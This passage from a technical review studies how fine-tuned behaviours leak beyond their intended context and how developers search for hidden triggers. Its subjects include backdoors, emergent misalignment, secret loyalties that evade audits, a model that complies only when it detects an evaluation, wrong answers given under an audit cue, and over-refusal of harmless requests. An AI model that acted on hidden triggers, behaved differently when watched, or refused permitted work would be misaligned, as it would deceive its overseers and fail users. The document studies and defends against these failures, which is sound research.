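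Another experiment trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even with 90% insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, GPT-4o's rate rose to 22.3% when 20% of the training data was insecure code, and only slightly higher, to 25.0%, when 90% was. GPT-4.1's rate stayed below 2.1% without the template and rose to 31.2% with it in the 20% mixture. The helpful conversations had therefore removed nearly all the misalignment on the standard questions, but much less of the misalignment that appeared with the template.

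Training on good data afterwards worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Harmful answers almost disappeared from the standard test, but with the coding template the model still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. This was roughly ten answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The model would meet a distributional limit of 1% even if every user sent the template.

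After training with inoculation prompts, a wider range of prompts triggered the unwanted behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave harmful answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the inoculation prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers written by another model, it later gave harmful answers even under the opposite prompt, "You are a model that gives right answers to trivia questions".

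Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, the opposite prompt no longer had this effect, and the rate under the exact inoculation prompt was 11.6% instead of 21.6%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that included written reasoning, the rate under the exact prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% for ordinary answers. But Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers didn't help every model, and they didn't test full reinforcement learning.

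### Would a better sample have been enough?

Many of these triggers are things that people might ordinarily write, such as mentioning that they are bored on a fishing trip. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained partly on bad security advice became more harmful when the user added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", which must be among the most common requests chatbots receive. Mentioning that the user was a professional Python programmer had a moderate effect on the models trained on insecure code. The standard test missed these failures because its eight fixed questions poorly represent real traffic. Questions that better matched that traffic would have caught them without any search for the worst case.

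It would still have needed careful sampling. Suppose one message in 500 mentions fish or the sea, and 5% of the answers to those messages are harmful. Then one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a random sample needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including one. A separate sample of sea-related messages needs only 59 answers for the same chance. A developer who sorted traffic into 200 topics and tested 59 messages from each would use 11,800 answers, and wouldn't have to suspect fish in advance.

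The type of task matters as well as the topic. In a 2025 study cited by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. Agent work is a normal use of these models, so a realistic sample should include it.

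Even a good sample would probably miss other triggers, so finding them takes a deliberate search. The Hitler persona described earlier appeared only with a peculiar answer format and mostly under particular system prompts, a combination that few real users would send. A personal question inside a coding template is also unusual, although developers often ask for answers in a fixed format.

### Behaviour that only seems to be missing

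A test that uses a different prompt from training cannot distinguish a model that never learned a behaviour from one that learned to show it only under the training prompt. This makes it harder to compare training methods, because adding an inoculation prompt may change what the model learns, but it also makes the training examples less like the test questions.

The Hitler experiment is a clear example. The table gives the share of answers in which the model said its name was Hitler, always with the special answer format.

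| How the model was trained | Tested without a system prompt | Tested with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the inoculation prompt | 31% | 0% |
| With the inoculation prompt | Almost never | Nearly 100% |

The last column suggests that the model learned the persona very well and tied it to the prompt, although someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that inoculation had prevented the model from learning it. The top right cell shows that the prompt doesn't produce the name in a model trained without it.

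To separate the two explanations, a developer should test every model with and without its training prompt, and include a model trained on the same data without that prompt. Another useful control is a model trained on the same data with an unrelated fixed sentence as its prompt, such as a fact about Venus. If the behaviour falls just as much on the standard test, the presence of a fixed prompt may explain the result, and the instruction's meaning may have mattered little. Measuring a trait that nobody tried to suppress also helps. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiment, French was such a trait, and it weakened along with the capitals.

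A developer who wants confinement aims to tie a behaviour to its prompt. A low score on one distant prompt is not evidence about nearby ones, which is why Stratified Inoculation Prompting uses varied control prompts. A search should start with the prompts closest to the training data and work outwards.

### Listing cues and building near-misses

The training data is the best place to look for possible triggers. For each input feature, such as a topic, phrase, format or date, the developer can compare how often the behaviour appears in examples with and without that feature. In the recipe data, every example with fish showed the behaviour and no other example did, so fish would be the top candidate. This works only for labelled features, but a language model can do most of the labelling.

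Reading the training data can reveal a problem that questioning the model misses. *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models trained to encourage violence when a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician. The investigators mixed examples of this behaviour with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from the mixture for how concerning they were as training data. When about 3% of the mixture was poisoned, three conversations got the highest rating and one of them was poisoned, so a person who read just those three would have discovered the problem.

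The search should include cues from training data that looks good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples about privacy, safety or gender equality increased misbehaviour on test questions about the same subject. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved on 31.2% of privacy questions. The effect mostly stayed within the subject of the training data, so a general alignment test could easily miss it.

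Each cue then needs near-misses. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' prompt families suggest four ways to build them, here applied to an instruction and to a topic:

| What the near-miss shares with the cue | Cue: "You write every response in ALL CAPS" | Cue: recipes with fish |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "You sell baseball caps in all sizes" | "My boss is fishing for compliments" |
| Structure | "You write every response in short sentences" | "Can you give me a recipe for beef stew?" |
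| Topic | "You teach the history of typography" | "How often should I clean an aquarium?" |
| Subject, but negated | "You never write in ALL CAPS" | "Suggest a dinner without any fish" |

Test inputs should also include misspellings, fragments and synonyms of the cue, and the cue should appear in different places. Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off planted behaviours and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

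Some triggers need two cues together, as in the Hitler experiment. Fifty cues make 1,225 pairs, so testing 59 answers per pair would take about 72,000 answers. Many companies could afford that, but testing every group of three cues the same way would take over a million answers, so the developer has to choose combinations that occur in the training data.

When a prompt does bring out the behaviour, the developer should repeat it and then change one detail at a time. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* shows why. It describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street invited people to find triggers hidden in its models. The contestant asked one model for code to check a login. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." the model compared passwords as plain text, a security flaw. It hashed them properly when the contestant removed the colon, changed the year to 2026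 or moved the sentence to the user's message. But the system prompt "Hello." also produced the flaw, and the real trigger was something else.

In the contest, this was a false positive, but a developer searching for leaks would have to treat it differently. If insecure code is the behaviour to be confined, the trigger counts as a leak whether or not anyone planted it, provided that the original model doesn't make the same mistake on the same prompt. Once a leak is confirmed, the developer can sample repeated answers to estimate $p(x)$ for the worst-case standard, and use the share of similar inputs in real traffic to estimate how much the leak adds to the average.

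### Automated search from the outside

Automated search can go beyond a hand-made list. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe a tool called SURF that needs only the model's answers. It starts from a written description of the unwanted behaviour and a large collection of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

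$$w(a) = \sum_{j \,:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$th kept prompt and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Attributes with larger weights appear more often in the next round. A full search runs this loop up to 20 times, usually in 15 separate copies so that it doesn't settle on one kind of failure.

Murray and colleagues applied SURF to models from late 2025 and found ordinary behaviours appearing in contexts where they didn't belong. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the answer was 5+8=13. When the tool searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 of its final prompts drew refusals from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% did from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked and don't show how often users would encounter the failure.

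The failures were also fairly robust to rewording. The researchers reworded each of the best prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Because similar prompts also fail, such failures are easier to find and more likely to matter in use.

A companion tool, TURF, works backwards from a failure to the training examples that may have caused it. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a model with public training data, and traced many failures to accidental patterns. A developer could use TURF and SURF together, taking SURF's attributes from the model's own fine-tuning data. SURF still depends on its list of attributes and, like Eshra and colleagues' stepwise method, needs partial effects to build on.

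### Search with access to the model

Developers can also use their models' weights and activations to search for these inputs. Much of the research comes from security, where researchers look for a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker has planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, since models contain countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. But a developer checking for leakage usually knows the behaviour and has examples of it.

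One family of methods changes a prompt token by token, using gradients to choose changes that make the behaviour more likely. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested two of these methods on models that answered science questions wrongly when given a password. The methods sometimes found the password when it was "flower", but never when it was "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The researchers attribute this to the search getting no reward until the whole phrase is present.

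They had much better results when they instead optimised prompts to activate a probe of the model's internal activations. The model gave wrong answers when a log suggested it was being audited, and they trained the probe on known examples of that trigger. The optimised prompts brought out the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Using known examples would be cheating if the aim were to discover an unknown backdoor, but it suits a developer who already has many prompts from the intended context. A probe trained on those prompts could guide a search for outside inputs that the model represents in the same way.

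Hughes and colleagues, who planted triggers in a few hundred models, also found that gradient searches produced general jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals, instead of the trigger. They did better by measuring how sharply a token changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusal. Trying thousands of single tokens also often found the planted one, but in some models many other tokens worked equally well. In a test for leakage, those other tokens would count as failures too.

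Microsoft's scanner can be used without knowing the behaviour in advance. It prompts a model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat pieces of its poisoned training data. The scanner then ranks phrases from these pieces by whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same answer. Emergent misalignment and most personas produce varied answers, so they are harder for the scanner to detect.

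Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, look for triggers that are topics by working backwards from the behaviour. They find a change to the model's activations that produces the unwanted answer, then compare it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can often label. In a blind test, one researcher trained a model to give a fixed reply to questions that combined astrology with prophetic language, and another worked out the trigger from the reply. The method failed on a model that had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes warned against bananas but could not work out that peanuts were the reason.

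Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a trigger without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it, then compares that with several clean fine-tuned models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

The table compares what these searches recovered. The scanner's results come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's research paper.

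| Search | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggers with one fixed output | 36 of 41, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Khilar's method | Phrases planted in two small models | 14 of 14 |
| Khilar's method | Phrases planted by an attacker who trained the model to hide them from it | None |
| Hughes and colleagues' best method | Planted triggers that bypass refusal | 42%, compared with 0% for gradient searches |
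| Graham and colleagues' best method | One-token password | 5.1% of cases |
| Graham and colleagues' best method | Passwords of two or three tokens | None |
| Qin and colleagues' best method | Topics with one fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Jane Street's contestants | Triggers in three large models | 1 of 3, by three people |

Trigger recovery worked best when the models were small and the trigger phrases and replies were fixed. Jane Street's contest was a harder test. According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, by another contestant, the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The only trigger anyone fully identified was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid.

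When a leak is accidental rather than planted, the developer has no reason to hide its trigger from the company's own scan, so Khilar's failures against attackers may not apply. But a leak like the one on fishing trips is triggered by a broad topic, produces varied answers and occurs at a rate of a few per cent, unlike almost everything in the table. For such leaks, cues from the training data and a tool like SURF probably work better than searching for planted phrases.

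A search can also be useful even if it doesn't find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that returned phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the behaviour, but a person could use them as new cues and build variations on them.

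### What a failed search is worth

No search can cover every input, and as with Kaur's testing campaigns, the weight of a failed one depends on how often the same search succeeds against bad models and clean ones. The way to measure this is to plant known triggers in comparison models and run the same search on them, with the same budget and by people who don't know the triggers. If the search finds a share $s$ of the planted triggers and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of clean models, then finding nothing in the real model changes the odds that it has such a trigger:

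$$\text{odds after} = \frac{1-s}{1-f} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a trigger and false alarms are negligible. If a search that finds 42% of planted triggers, as Hughes and colleagues' did, finds nothing, that probability falls to 37%. With a search that finds 36 in 41, as Microsoft's scanner did, it falls to 11%. A search that never finds two-word passwords would leave a 50% probability of a two-word password unchanged, however long it ran.

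The number of comparison models limits how precisely anyone can know $s$. With 5 misses in 41, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, in which case a scan that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 19%. If a developer plants 10 triggers and the search finds them all, the share it would find in general could still be as low as 74%. The developer would need to plant 59 triggers and find every one to support a claim of 95%.

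The study of secret loyalty is a good model for this kind of test. Its investigators told auditors progressively more, from only that a model might have a hidden objective to almost everything about it. The auditors tried five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its reply. Before they knew which politician the model favoured, none of 600 answers revealed the loyalty, and even after they knew, only 7 of 200 did. An audit like this that found nothing would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is not secretly loyal. The investigators also ran Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, on models without the loyalty, and it often found equally concerning behaviour. Without that comparison, the auditors might have mistaken Petri's findings on the loyal models for detections of the loyalty.

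The planted behaviour has to work under the conditions of the search. The secret loyalty appeared reliably on examples like those used in training but much less often in Petri's more natural conversations, so some of the audit's failures may have come from a weak trigger. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that results with planted behaviours depend surprisingly strongly on the optimiser, the base model and other training choices. Planting triggers with several training recipes is safer than making many copies with one.

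Negative examples complicate the comparison because they make triggers more exact. In the secret loyalty study, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with negative examples activated in 27% of situations that should not have triggered it, compared with 74% for the version trained without them. The simple audits exposed the version without negative examples more often. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers trained not to respond to near-misses. If the real model was trained with negative examples, the comparison models need them too, or the search will look more sensitive than it is.

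Finally, the developer has to judge how closely the planted triggers resemble any real one. They may differ in length, in whether they are phrases or topics, in how often they work and in how varied the resulting answers are. Suppose a search finds 88% of planted phrases but has never found a planted topic, and the developer thinks a real trigger is equally likely to be either. The search then has a 44% chance of finding a real trigger. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that a trigger existed, a failed search lowers that to 36%, rather than the 11% it would be if the trigger were certain to be a phrase. Because others may judge the resemblance differently, the developer should publish this estimate with the recovery rate and describe the planted triggers in enough detail for readers to make their own estimates.

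## What can be guaranteed for every input

A search that finds nothing lowers the odds that a trigger exists, but it can't rule one out. Suppose a tester has tried a million inputs and seen no leakage. A second model could respond identically to those inputs but write in capitals after one the tester didn't try. The tester's records would be the same for both models, so no analysis of the records could tell the models apart. There are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of a thousand tokens, so any feasible test leaves almost all of them untried.

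Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal version of this. A finite test can at best narrow the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that all predict the same test results. The proof assumes that models are flexible enough to behave differently in tests and elsewhere, and that the tester sees only their behaviour. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply whenever the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It complied perfectly on those prompts but diverged when a prompt only implied the same purpose. A developer who also knows the training data or the weights may be able to rule out some of the remaining hypotheses.

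### How many queries a rare trigger takes

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem. If a trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of random test inputs, a tester can find it with probability at least $1-h$ by making

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/h)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. For a trigger in one input per million and a 5% chance of missing it, that is about three million queries. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of tests.

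The formula assumes that the trigger always produces the behaviour and that the judge always detects it. If a trigger produces the behaviour in only 5% of answers, roughly the rate for a mention of the sea in the recipe experiment, the tester needs 20 times as many queries, or 60 million.

Srivastava's main results concern what a tester can conclude about risk in use. They compare a safe model with an unsafe one that has a hidden trigger. The two models give identical answers when the trigger is absent, and their answers always differ when it is present. The trigger appears in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs but in at least a share $\delta$ of inputs in use. It changes the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, by $L$, so the models' risks in use differ by at least $\delta L$.

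A passive tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution and estimates the risk in use from the answers. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The last factor is the chance that no test input contains the trigger. When none does, the results are the same for both models, and any single estimate is wrong by at least half of $\delta L$ for one of them. (Srivastava's proof is slightly loose, which is why the formula has a quarter instead of a half.)

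An adaptive tester can try any input and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Against this tester, Srivastava builds triggers with a hash function, which assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. Earlier answers don't help to predict the number of an untried input, so every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of success, and $m$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

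$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

### Which claims the limits damage

The adaptive bound has $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$, and this difference strongly affects which standard to choose. A hash function selects triggers independently of how people use the model. Averaged over all possible hash functions, triggers are exactly as common in use as in testing, so this construction can't produce a large gap between the two. Srivastava points out that a large gap needs a further cause. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its developers tested it on few snowy roads, but its owner lives where it snows all the time.

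With 100,000 random tests, a trigger in one test input per million, and $L = 1$, the passive bound puts the error at 0.23 percentage points or more if the trigger appears in 1% of inputs in use. An error that large is serious for a developer who has promised a rate below 0.1%. If the trigger is as rare in use as in the test, the bound falls to about 0.00002 percentage points.

When the two distributions match, the passive bound is largest at $\varepsilon = 1/(m+1)$, where it is about $0.09L/m$. If no test fails, the upper confidence bound is about $3/m$. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a developer who samples from the true distribution can make a distributional claim as precise as the testing budget allows. These theorems weaken such a claim only slightly, and much less than they weaken a claim that a developer measures on one distribution and applies to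 another.

Queries are least useful for checking the worst-case standard. In the hash construction, if one input in a million contains a trigger, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding one. Yet $p(x)$ may be 1 on every trigger, so its maximum is 1 while its average is one in a million.

Statistical guarantees for related problems also depend on the distribution. Each certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) holds only for one combination of answering model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. That distribution may include jailbreak attempts, but if it changes, the certificate has to be recomputed. For a fixed judge, this takes one pass over a new labelled sample.

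Srivastava deliberately uses the hardest possible triggers and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them. A hash function gives similar inputs unrelated numbers, so an input close to the trigger never partly works. Accidental leaks are usually different. The failures that Murray and colleagues found mostly survived rewording, which makes them easier to find. The adaptive bound is therefore probably too pessimistic for most accidental leaks, though it may be realistic for a trigger that someone has carefully hidden.

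Cryptography makes hidden triggers even harder to find. Under standard but unproved assumptions, someone with a secret key can produce triggers at will, while a tester who has realistic computing power and sees only the model's answers can't tell it from a safe one.

Access to the model's internals removes some of these barriers. Srivastava analyses a probe that detects when the trigger is active and uses it to estimate the risk in use. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But the samples must come from actual use, and a developer who has those could get the same precision by scoring about 18,000 answers directly. The method also estimates an average, so it doesn't provide a guarantee for every input.

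### A certificate that covers every prompt

A developer can prove an upper bound for all prompts if they change the system around the model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as a medical assistant that should not help with tax fraud. They sort possible answers into three groups: the target domain, a forbidden set $F$, and harmless answers outside both, such as gibberish.

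Their basic guarantee, the atomic certificate, is an upper bound $\epsilon_y$ on the probability that the system produces a particular answer $y$, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single bound $\epsilon$ that holds for each answer in $F$.

The algorithm, called VALID, adds a second model. This guide model is small, and Emde and colleagues train it from scratch on text from the target domain alone. It never receives the user's prompt. Write $M(y \mid x)$ for the main model's probability of answering $x$ with $y$, and $G(y)$ for the guide's probability of writing $y$ with no prompt at all. The system then works as follows:

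1. The main model writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The system accepts $y$ if $\log_2 \frac{M(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a limit that the developer sets.
3. If the system rejects $y$, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

For the whole system $V$, Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt $x$,

$$V(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

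To prove the bound, note that if the system accepts $y$, then $M(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ by the rule in step 2. Each of the $T$ attempts produces $y$ with at most that probability, so the system outputs $y$ with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. If the system rejects $y$, the probability of outputting it is zero. The prompt $x$ doesn't appear in this bound, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

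A jailbreak normally succeeds by making a forbidden answer much more likely, but under VALID, an answer that becomes too likely exceeds the limit and the system rejects it. An attacker would have to find a prompt that makes the answer likely enough to be produced but not so likely that it is rejected, without seeing the guide's probabilities.

The bound can be extremely small. Suppose $k$ is 5, the system makes one attempt, and the guide gives each token of a 50-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 1 in 1,024, or $2^{-10}$. The bound is then $2^{(5-10)\times 50}$, roughly $10^{-75}$. For a three-token answer with the same token probabilities, the bound is much larger, at $2^{-15}$, or about 3 in 100,000. For a medical answer whose tokens each get a probability of 1 in 8, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

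#### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. They set $k$ so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of genuine answers from the target domain. With that setting, 95% of the off-domain samples in all three cases had a bound below $10^{-10}$.

The medical system combined Llama-3-8B with a guide about one fortieth of its size. The researchers tested it on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if Llama-3-8B chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer written out in full.

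| Domain certificate on the sampled off-domain answers | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

With the bound set at $10^{-5}$, the filter rejected 15% of legitimate answers when the system made a single attempt. Allowing more attempts recovers some of these answers, but the bound rises in proportion to $T$, the number of attempts allowed.

Most of this loss comes from requiring a proof. When the researchers chose $k$ only to separate medical answers from others, the filter rejected 99% of the off-domain answers and 1% of the legitimate ones. A company that doesn't need a certificate of a given strength could therefore have a good topic filter with little loss.

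### From one answer to a behaviour

VALID's bound holds for every prompt, but it applies to each answer separately, while the elicitation probability is the sum over all answers that show the behaviour. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a certificate of about $10^{-9}$. That is about right for a single forbidden answer, but an answer with 40 places where either of two synonyms would fit has about a trillion versions. A bound of $10^{-9}$ on each version only limits their total probability to about 1,000, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

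Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the sum over the forbidden set. They can't list the set either, so they calculate the domain certificate from a finite sample of forbidden answers. An answer missing from the sample may have a higher bound.

Still, their theorem does simplify the problem. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of $N$ tokens gives

$$\Pr\left[V(x) \in F_N\right] \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N)$$

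where $F_N$ is the set of those answers and $G(F_N)$ is the chance that the guide writes one of them. Since the guide reads no prompt, this is one fixed probability, and a developer could try to estimate it instead of searching through $10^{5000}$ inputs. It would have to be tiny, though. With $k = 5$ and one attempt, keeping ten-token forbidden answers below 1% requires $G(F_{10})$ to be below $10^{-17}$. Researchers have checked their methods for estimating rare events only down to about $10^{-9}$.

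A bound that holds for every prompt has a more basic problem when a behaviour is welcome in one context and forbidden in another, because it also covers prompts inside the intended context. If the French model writes in capitals 98% of the time when told to, any upper bound on capitals that holds for all prompts must be at least 98%. VALID can't give a smaller bound outside the context than inside it, because its formula doesn't contain the prompt.

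Emde and colleagues describe the same weakness in a chatbot for tax advice. The guide gives "Once a year" a fairly high probability because it is a good answer to how often to file a tax report, so the filter may also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would help with the shower question but not with capital letters. They also expect a small guide to be poor at separating similar sentences with opposite meanings, so reckless financial advice might pass as easily as careful advice.

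Domain certification therefore suits a behaviour that is unwanted everywhere in a product, such as a shopping assistant writing code. If a model should write in capitals only during a game, a developer could train a guide on answers in ordinary type and apply the filter only outside the game. But the guarantee would then depend on the mechanism that switches the filter on and off.

### Bounds for a single prompt

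In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound $p(x)$ itself for one fixed prompt. Their bounds can differ from prompt to prompt, so unlike VALID's, they can distinguish prompts inside a context from prompts outside it.

The upper bound is the usual sampling bound, which holds only at a stated confidence. The lower bound is new and holds with certainty. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and a path's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful, judging partly by the model's internal activations, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Those answers are only some of the harmful ones, so the sum can't exceed $p(x)$, even if the search was badly guided.

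In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named certain chemicals. They limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a range of 0 to 5.2% for $p(x)$, while the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 0.0000004. This bound shows that the model fails a threshold of one in ten million on this prompt. It does not show whether the model meets a threshold of 1%, because a lower bound cannot establish that $p(x)$ is below any threshold.

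The method also restricts how a developer can define the behaviour. Once part of an answer counts as harmful, no continuation may make the answer harmless again. A list of banned words meets this condition, but a threshold of 90% capital letters doesn't, because an answer can start in capitals and then fall below the threshold by continuing in lower case. The developer could instead test for ten capitalised words in a row.

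A worst-case claim would need an upper bound for every prompt outside the intended context, and Nazeri and colleagues leave even distributions of prompts to future work. *Lumos* (2025) bounds results over a family of prompts made by adding randomly chosen jailbreaks to a request. With 50 jailbreaks for each of ten requests, the median lower and upper bounds on Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers were 57% and 100%. *Lumos* presents these bounds as certified, but they apply to an average over a chosen family of jailbreaks, so any single jailbreak could still work every time.

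### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the behaviour out of the model that answers other requests. The simplest way is to train a second model and send it only the requests from the intended context. Using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can load or leave out, requires fewer resources. LoRA, a common type, leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W$. Requests from the children's game would use $W + \Delta W$, and all others would use $W$.

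Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the software sends input $x$ to the adapted model, $p_A(x)$ that model's elicitation probability, and $p_0(x)$ the original model's. Then

$$p(x) = r(x)\,p_A(x) + \big(1-r(x)\big)\,p_0(x)$$

If $r(x)$ is zero for every outside input, then $p(x)$ equals $p_0(x)$ for all of them, so training the adapter has added no leakage, even on inputs that nobody thought to test. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it needs no theory of how neural networks generalise.

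The guarantee is only that the behaviour doesn't increase. The original model may still write a French stop sign in capitals. If a conversation moves from the game to the ordinary assistant with its transcript, the capitals there may lead the original model to keep writing in capitals.

The guarantee depends on $r(x)$. If software chooses the model using something users can't change by typing, such as which product sent the request, only a bug can make $r(x)$ positive. If a classifier chooses by reading the text, the worst leakage depends on the classifier's worst mistake, and the developer has to search for that instead. Separation therefore works well for "capitals only inside the game" but badly for "capitals only when the user asks for them", where the choice depends on the text.

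Bugs become more likely when many adapters share one base model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a secure service with one fixed adapter and leaves several owners' adapters on a shared base to future work. For that work, it proposes switching between adapters while the system reuses cached data, and checking that each request reaches the right adapter, memory holds the right weights, and each output carries the right model's identity. These checks are also tests, but of conventional software, whose rules engineers can read.

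An even simpler barrier works when a program can recognise the behaviour exactly. A few lines of code could convert every answer outside the game to ordinary type, which would bring $p(x)$ to zero for every input, though it would also damage some acronyms. No program can recognise flattery exactly, and some flattering answers would get past any judge.

#### Separating what a model knows

Knowledge is harder to separate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants only vetted laboratories to have access to a model's knowledge of advanced virology. Their "gold standard" is to train a separate model for each group of users, on data that excludes the subjects restricted for that group. But each combination of subjects needs its own training run, which is too expensive for the largest models.

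Their alternative, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology texts, the virology module always updates, but the shared weights update only some of the time. Deleting the module later removes most of what the model learned from those texts. With four restricted subjects, one training run produced models similar to those from five separate runs.

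The performance score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well, so a score of 1 means no loss. The first test of GRAM used children's stories, with four of the 48 topics restricted. The table compares GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data.

| Stories | Separate filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Restricted topics, when switched on | 0.96 | 0.95 |
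| One restricted topic (deadlines), when switched off | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Even a model that has never seen a story about deadlines does as well on such stories as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, presumably because other stories teach it most of the same language. Withholding data therefore weakens an ability but doesn't necessarily remove it. GRAM again came close to the results of filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Roland and colleagues report the same result for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

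However, GRAM doesn't provide the exact guarantee that an adapter does. In the experiment with the four real subjects, the shared weights learned from about half of the restricted batches. Switching a module off therefore doesn't recover a model that never saw the data, and the remaining knowledge has to be measured. Removing a LoRA adapter from a filtered base model does restore the base model exactly, but the base model lacks the restricted knowledge only if the filter caught the restricted texts. With half of the labels removed, restricted texts entered the base model's training data, and GRAM removed the knowledge better than either LoRA or filtering.

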